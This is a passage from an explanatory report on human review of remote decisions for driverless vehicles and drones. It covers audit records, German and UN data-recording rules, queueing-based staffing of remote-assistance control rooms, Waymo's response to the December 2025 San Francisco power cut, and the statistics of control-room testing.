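| Severity and reason | Caution: above 95°C and rising; needs a decision within 40 seconds | Whether the grade followed the rules |
| Candidate actions and scores | Field 20.5, base 29.7, land at once 34.5, continue 58.2; chance of failure 0.5% a minute; none removed | Whether an action was missing or badly scored |
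| What the pilot saw | Saved image of the screen from 10:42:08, with both temperatures; pilot opened the map at 10:42:15 | Whether the pilot had the evidence to disagree |
| Answer | Pilot 14 approved the field at 10:42:31 | Who decided, and how quickly |
| Checks | Identity, expiry, facts and limits passed at 10:42:32; chance of failure now 0.6% | Whether the approval was still sound |
| Command executed | Fly to field 2 and land; flight controller accepted at 10:42:32 | Whether the drone received what the pilot approved |
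| Outcome | Landed at 10:44:02; monitor did not intervene | What happened next |

If the record contained only "landed in field 2", it would not show whether the pilot had reviewed the landing properly. Another pilot who approved it after one second, without looking at the temperatures, would leave the same record. The outcome would not settle the question either, because a good decision can end badly. The flight to the field carried a 0.7% chance of motor failure, so about one such flight in 140 would fail even if every pilot chose correctly. An investigator who knew only the action and the outcome might blame a pilot who had been careful, or fail to notice a careless review.

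Even the full record can't prove that the pilot paid attention. The pilot took 23 seconds to answer, but might have spent 20 of them on another drone. Opening the map is better evidence of attention, but it doesn't show what the pilot noticed.

The saved screen image matters because software at the desk can change the data before displaying them. In the Austin school bus case, the published question and answer don't show whether the assistant had a clear view of the stop arms. The clocks on the drone and at the desk also have to be synchronized, or the answer might appear to come before the question.

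The entry for the executed command should come from the flight controller. Ramos Silva and Burke traced some failed missions to status messages that described the whole mission but were based on data from only one leg. They conclude that the part of the system that tracks the mission should also report on it. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about their company's automation software. Its reviewers check the recorded data and rule decisions, not a language model's account of itself. If a pilot reads a model's rationale, the record should include it only as something the pilot saw.

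The system should also record rejected proposals, unanswered ones and commands that a check blocked. Without a record of blocked commands, an operator can't find out how often the monitor blocks correct decisions. Ramos Silva and Burke's server logs every blocked command in a file that it only adds to. But the log has no digital signature, so someone who gained control of the server might be able to alter it unnoticed. A signature or a copy held by another organisation would make this harder.

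### What German law requires operators to store

Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act lists 13 kinds of data that the keeper of a driverless vehicle must store. The table compares this list with the record above, using the text of Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909) as amended up to November 2023.

| Part of the audit record | What section 1g lists |
|---|---|
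| Inputs | Position, speed, acceleration, weather and surroundings, network delay and bandwidth |
| Software version | Included with the system monitoring data |
| Severity and reason | Not listed |
| Candidate actions and scores | Not listed |
| What the supervisor saw | Not listed |
| Answer | Number and times of released manoeuvres; commands and information sent to the vehicle |
| Command executed | No separate entry, though the movement data would help |

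The other items are the vehicle's identification number, when it used autonomous driving, the state of its lights and power supply, and which safety systems switched on or off and what triggered them.

The keeper must store the data when the technical supervisor intervenes, an accident or near miss occurs, the vehicle changes lanes or swerves unexpectedly, or its operation is disrupted. An investigator could use the data to establish that a supervisor released a manoeuvre at 8:14 over a slow connection, but not whether the supervisor could see the oncoming lane. Declining to release a manoeuvre might leave no entry, because the list counts only releases and the section doesn't specify whether declining is an intervention.

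The Federal Motor Transport Authority may collect the data to monitor safety. It must delete its copy when it no longer needs it, and no later than three years after the vehicle goes out of service. This deadline does not apply to the keeper's copy. After an accident involving the vehicle, people with a legal claim can ask the keeper for the data they need to pursue it.

### The UN rules on data recording

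The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must have a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185 and includes cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles covered. The regulation doesn't cover drones, so the pipeline operator would have to look elsewhere for recording rules.

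Sources differ on when the regulation takes effect. UN News expected it to do so about a month after adoption. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, gives late 2026 or early 2027. An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later dates fit the procedure better because, according to a United Nations (2026) notice, a regulation takes effect on a set date for countries that haven't objected or chosen to delay applying it.

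A proposed amendment to the March 2026 draft of the recording rules made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The final June version changed the recording specifications again, so manufacturers should check the adopted text before they build to the seven-second figure. The working group on data storage also planned separate guidance for July on what counts as "readily accessible" data.

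Seven seconds of images would often not be enough to judge a remote decision. In the manhole simulation, the operator approved the path at 61 seconds. If the car had hit something at 70 seconds, the images would have begun at 63, two seconds after the approval. They could show the crash but not the scene the operator based the decision on. A manufacturer that wants to examine remote decisions should therefore also save the images from each request for help.

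## Staffing the control room and testing it under load

The record of a remote decision can look faultless even if the car blocked a junction for ten minutes before anyone opened its request. How long a vehicle waits depends on how many others need help and how many reviewers are free. Operators can plan staffing for an ordinary day with a short calculation, but the calculation fails when one event causes hundreds of vehicles to request help at once.

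### How many reviewers a fleet needs

The average number of busy reviewers is

busy reviewers = vehicles × requests per vehicle per minute × minutes per request

Suppose that 3,000 cars each send one help request an hour and that a reviewer needs one minute per request (invented figures). That averages 50 requests a minute, enough to keep 50 reviewers busy. But the operator needs more than 50, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers can't work ahead during quiet minutes. The longest acceptable wait determines how many more.

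Call centres estimate this with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that calls arrive independently and vary randomly in length:

share of requests that wait longer than t = C × e^(−(s − b) × t / h)

Here s is the number of reviewers on duty, b is the average number busy, h is the handling time and C is the share of requests that have to wait at all. For the 3,000 cars, the formula gives these results:

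| Reviewers on duty | Requests that wait at all | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 84% | 51% |
| 52 | 70% | 26% |
| 55 | 38% | 3% |
| 60 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 70 | 0.5% | Almost none |

An operator who wants at least 95% of requests to reach a reviewer within 30 seconds needs 55 reviewers. A 30-second wait might suit cars parked at the kerb, but a drone pilot with 12 seconds to answer a warning can't wait in a queue.

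Dividing reviewers into specialist teams makes waits longer. If ten separate teams of seven shared the same work equally, 32% of requests would wait and 12% would wait over 30 seconds. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, published with Interiano's, Waymo said it matches each request only with an assistant certified for that kind of request. This should improve the answers, but some assistants may be idle while requests they can't take wait.

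Breaks also increase the number of staff needed. May Mobility's assistants spend 80 minutes of an 8.25-hour shift on breaks, so they are at their desks 84% of the time. At that rate, an operator needs about 84 people on shift to keep 70 desks filled. Keeping those desks filled around the clock, seven days a week, would take about 350 employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

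### Waymo's 70 assistants

Waymo stated on 17 February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide "at any given time", for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The company must therefore employ more than that in total. The 70 include the Event Response Team, which handles collisions and talks to the police, so fewer than 70 are free for routine questions. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the assistants as overseeing the cars, though they only answer requests.

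Waymo's weekly total of 400,000 rides is a better guide to how busy its assistants are than the ratio of about 43 cars to each assistant. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride. That would be enough for ten requests per ride at ten seconds each, but fewer than two at a minute each. The published figures therefore put an upper limit on how much help the cars could be getting, but they can't be used to work out how often the cars request it.

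Waymo also told the senator that it plans staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, so 70 is probably an average. That figure may also be out of date, because the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November 2026. The same ratio would put about 105 assistants on duty. Waymo reports that its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves, which would reduce the number needed, but expanding to new cities could increase it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo deploying cars to 15 US cities while the cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared to handle.

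### The missing request rates

To check whether an operator has enough reviewers, outsiders would need to know how often its vehicles ask for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey put this question to seven companies in February 2026 and found that all seven refused to disclose the figure. Their replies to the senator give different reasons:

| Company | Response on how often assistants intervene |
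|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies |
| May Mobility | The figure is confidential, keeps changing and isn't comparable between companies |
| Motional | Gave no rate, but described how the mix of requests had changed |
| Nuro | Details could harm security or privacy, or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets for unanswered questions in general |
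| Waymo | The figure is a trade secret that would help competitors |
| Zoox | Gave neither a rate nor a reason |

May Mobility's point about comparison has some merit. At Waymo, a request can be a check on whether the car is clean or a question about how to get around an obstacle, so a total that combines them means little. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers, so a raw count would exaggerate their dependence on people. Companies could address both problems by reporting each kind of request separately and how many needed an answer.

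Motional replied that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The company attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance, but without the total number of interactions, outsiders can't tell whether its cars request less help overall.

Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding waiting times. A competitor would learn little from the fact that 99% of urgent requests got an answer within 20 seconds, but a city could use it to judge whether stopped cars will block its streets. When announcing its findings, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate and said the senator was preparing legislation with reporting requirements.

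### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which backed up, and the slow answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

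The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company's representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars at first treated the dark junctions as four-way stops and carried on. By evening, more of them were sending requests for confirmation, and some stayed at junctions while they waited for a response.

In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Spread over those 11 hours, 7,000 crossings come to fewer than 11 a minute. Seventy assistants who each cleared one request a minute could have confirmed every crossing, so the average doesn't explain the backlog. The requests probably came in a much shorter burst. Cars that got stuck may also have needed longer conversations, and the assistants still had the rest of the fleet to help. (Waymo's figure of 70 dates from two months later.)

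People trying to reach Waymo also faced delays during the surge. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. The city's emergency department called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, records that Waymo blamed the surge in assistance requests for the hotline delays as well, so the hotline was hardest to reach when fire crews were most likely to need a robotaxi moved out of their way.

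The full effect on emergency services is unclear. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the regulator in January of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. In comments to the regulator, San Francisco cited three events that directly affected the fire department's response, but cautioned that its records couldn't give a comprehensive view.

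Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the two are hard to separate here because the cars' software determined when requests for confirmation were sent, while management decided how many people would be there to answer them and when to suspend the service.

### What Waymo changed

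During the outage, Waymo paused its service in the area, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the whole fleet more information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A rule that suits 50 cars can overload the control room when 800 cars follow it, so an operator should recalculate the demand from each kind of request whenever the fleet grows.

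Whether asking less often is an improvement depends on how often the assistants had been correcting the cars, and Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include that figure.

City supervisors doubted in March that the promised changes were enough. KQED later reported that supervisor Bilal Mahmood had sent a letter of inquiry about another traffic breakdown, which happened on 4 July 2026. That breakdown may have had a different cause, so it doesn't show that the changes failed.

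### When requests double for half an hour

The invented fleet of 3,000 cars shows how quickly a queue can form. Seventy reviewers can clear 70 requests a minute and normally receive 50. A power cut then doubles the requests to 100 a minute for 30 minutes, and the queue grows by 30 a minute:

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
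| 10 | 300 | 4 minutes |
| 30 | 900 | 13 minutes |
| 50 | 500 | 7 minutes |
| 75 | 0 | None |

After 30 minutes the requests fall back to 50 a minute, but the reviewers can reduce the queue by only 20 a minute, so they need another 45 minutes to clear it. The 5,250 requests that arrive during those 75 minutes wait 6.4 minutes on average. The example assumes that cars keep sending requests at the same rate while others are stuck, and that no car withdraws a request or resolves its problem without help.

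A manager who looked only at the day's average workload could miss the effects of the surge. On a normal day, the reviewers are busy 71% of the time. The surge adds 1,500 requests to the usual 72,000, which raises that figure to 73%.

The Erlang C table is misleading for the same reason. Its result that 70 reviewers almost never keep anyone waiting holds only if each car's request is independent of the others. When independent requests average 50 a minute, the number usually varies by about seven either way, so 100 in a minute would practically never happen by chance. But a power cut, a parade or a faulty software update can produce 100 requests a minute for half an hour. Planners therefore need to list the events that could make many vehicles ask at once and calculate a queue for each.

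### Shortening the queue

| Change to the example | Longest queue | Longest wait | Time to clear after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 30 extra reviewers after 15 minutes | 450 | 4.5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 94 reviewers from the start | 180 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Cars settle half the extra requests themselves | 150 | 2 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

The last change has about the same effect as keeping 24 more reviewers on duty at all times, which helps explain why Waymo changed its software. Motional told the senator that its training takes about 60 days, so during an emergency an operator can call in reviewers who are already trained but can't hire and train new ones in time.

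An operator can also reduce the number of vehicles that need help. In its letter to the senator, Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more assistants or transfers requests to another centre. Making fewer cars available works best early, because turning away new passengers doesn't move 900 cars that are already waiting.

The order in which reviewers answer requests also matters. A car blocking a fire station's exit should be helped before one at the kerb, even if its request came later. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each assistant sees only one car's request.

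One reviewer could also answer for a whole group of cars, for example by confirming that the traffic lights are out across a district. This would replace hundreds of requests with one. A mistake would then affect hundreds of cars, so a second person should check the answer, and each car should still look for cross traffic before it goes.

### Testing the whole chain before use

Companies already test their assistants individually. Waymo trains its staff with recordings of real events, and May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into simulations. The testing organisation TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and spent several days observing training and daily operations at one site. These methods can reveal a badly trained assistant or a missing procedure. But in San Francisco, the queue would have grown even if every assistant had answered every question correctly.

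A test of the whole chain has to run from the alert in the vehicle to the command that comes back, with real reviewers at real desks. The vehicles can be simulated. Four kinds of test cover the main ways in which the chain can break:

| Test | What the operator does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated surge | Sends hundreds of requests with one cause, on top of normal work | Longest waits, vehicles blocking traffic, time to clear the queue |
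| Lost links | Cuts off one vehicle, then a district, then a control centre | Whether each vehicle takes its fallback action, and what happens when the link returns |
| Planted wrong proposals | Mixes known mistakes with genuine requests | Share of mistakes that reviewers catch |
| Unannounced drill | Runs one of the other tests without telling the shift | How soon staff notice, call for help and suspend the service |

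The loss of a control centre should be tested separately because it removes reviewers without reducing requests. Waymo has four centres and automatically reassigns work if one fails. If the 70 reviewers in the invented example were spread evenly over four sites, losing one site would leave about 52. The earlier table shows that 26% of requests would then wait over 30 seconds on an ordinary day. When a broken link is restored, hundreds of vehicles may resend their requests at once, so the test should continue until the queue is empty.

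Operators should plant wrong proposals during a surge as well as on quiet days, because reviewers who rush can keep the queue short while missing more errors. If the 70 reviewers cut their time per request from 60 seconds to 40, they can clear 105 requests a minute and no queue forms. But if 2% of the surge's 3,000 proposals are wrong, and rushing lowers the share that reviewers catch from 60% to 30%, they will approve 42 wrong proposals instead of 24.

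A planted proposal must look genuine to the reviewer, and the system must keep the reviewer's answer from reaching any vehicle. Planting one for every 100 requests would give the operator 30 results an hour and take up less than 1% of the reviewers' time. If mistakes were much more common in tests than in service, reviewers would learn to expect them, and the results would overstate their performance in service.

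Unannounced drills matter because managers tend to put their best people on a scheduled test. A drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would show whether the night shift can reach anyone with the authority to pause the service. The operator should also have someone call the first responders' hotline during the drill and time how long it takes to get an answer. Staff need to know in advance that some drills will be unannounced, and the person running one needs a way to stop it immediately if a real emergency begins.

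### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a control room handles 300 test requests without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

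With a 1% failure rate, the control room could pass the test and still fail on 720 of the invented cars' 72,000 daily requests. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Simulated vehicles make that feasible for software checks, but it is hard to do when each trial needs a person's attention.

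The trials also have to be independent. If 300 simulated cars ask for help during one simulated power cut, the operator has tested 300 requests but only one power cut. Even after ten separate power-cut drills without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. An operator who changes the software or staffing rules after the fifth drill can't simply count all ten together, because the first five tested a different system.
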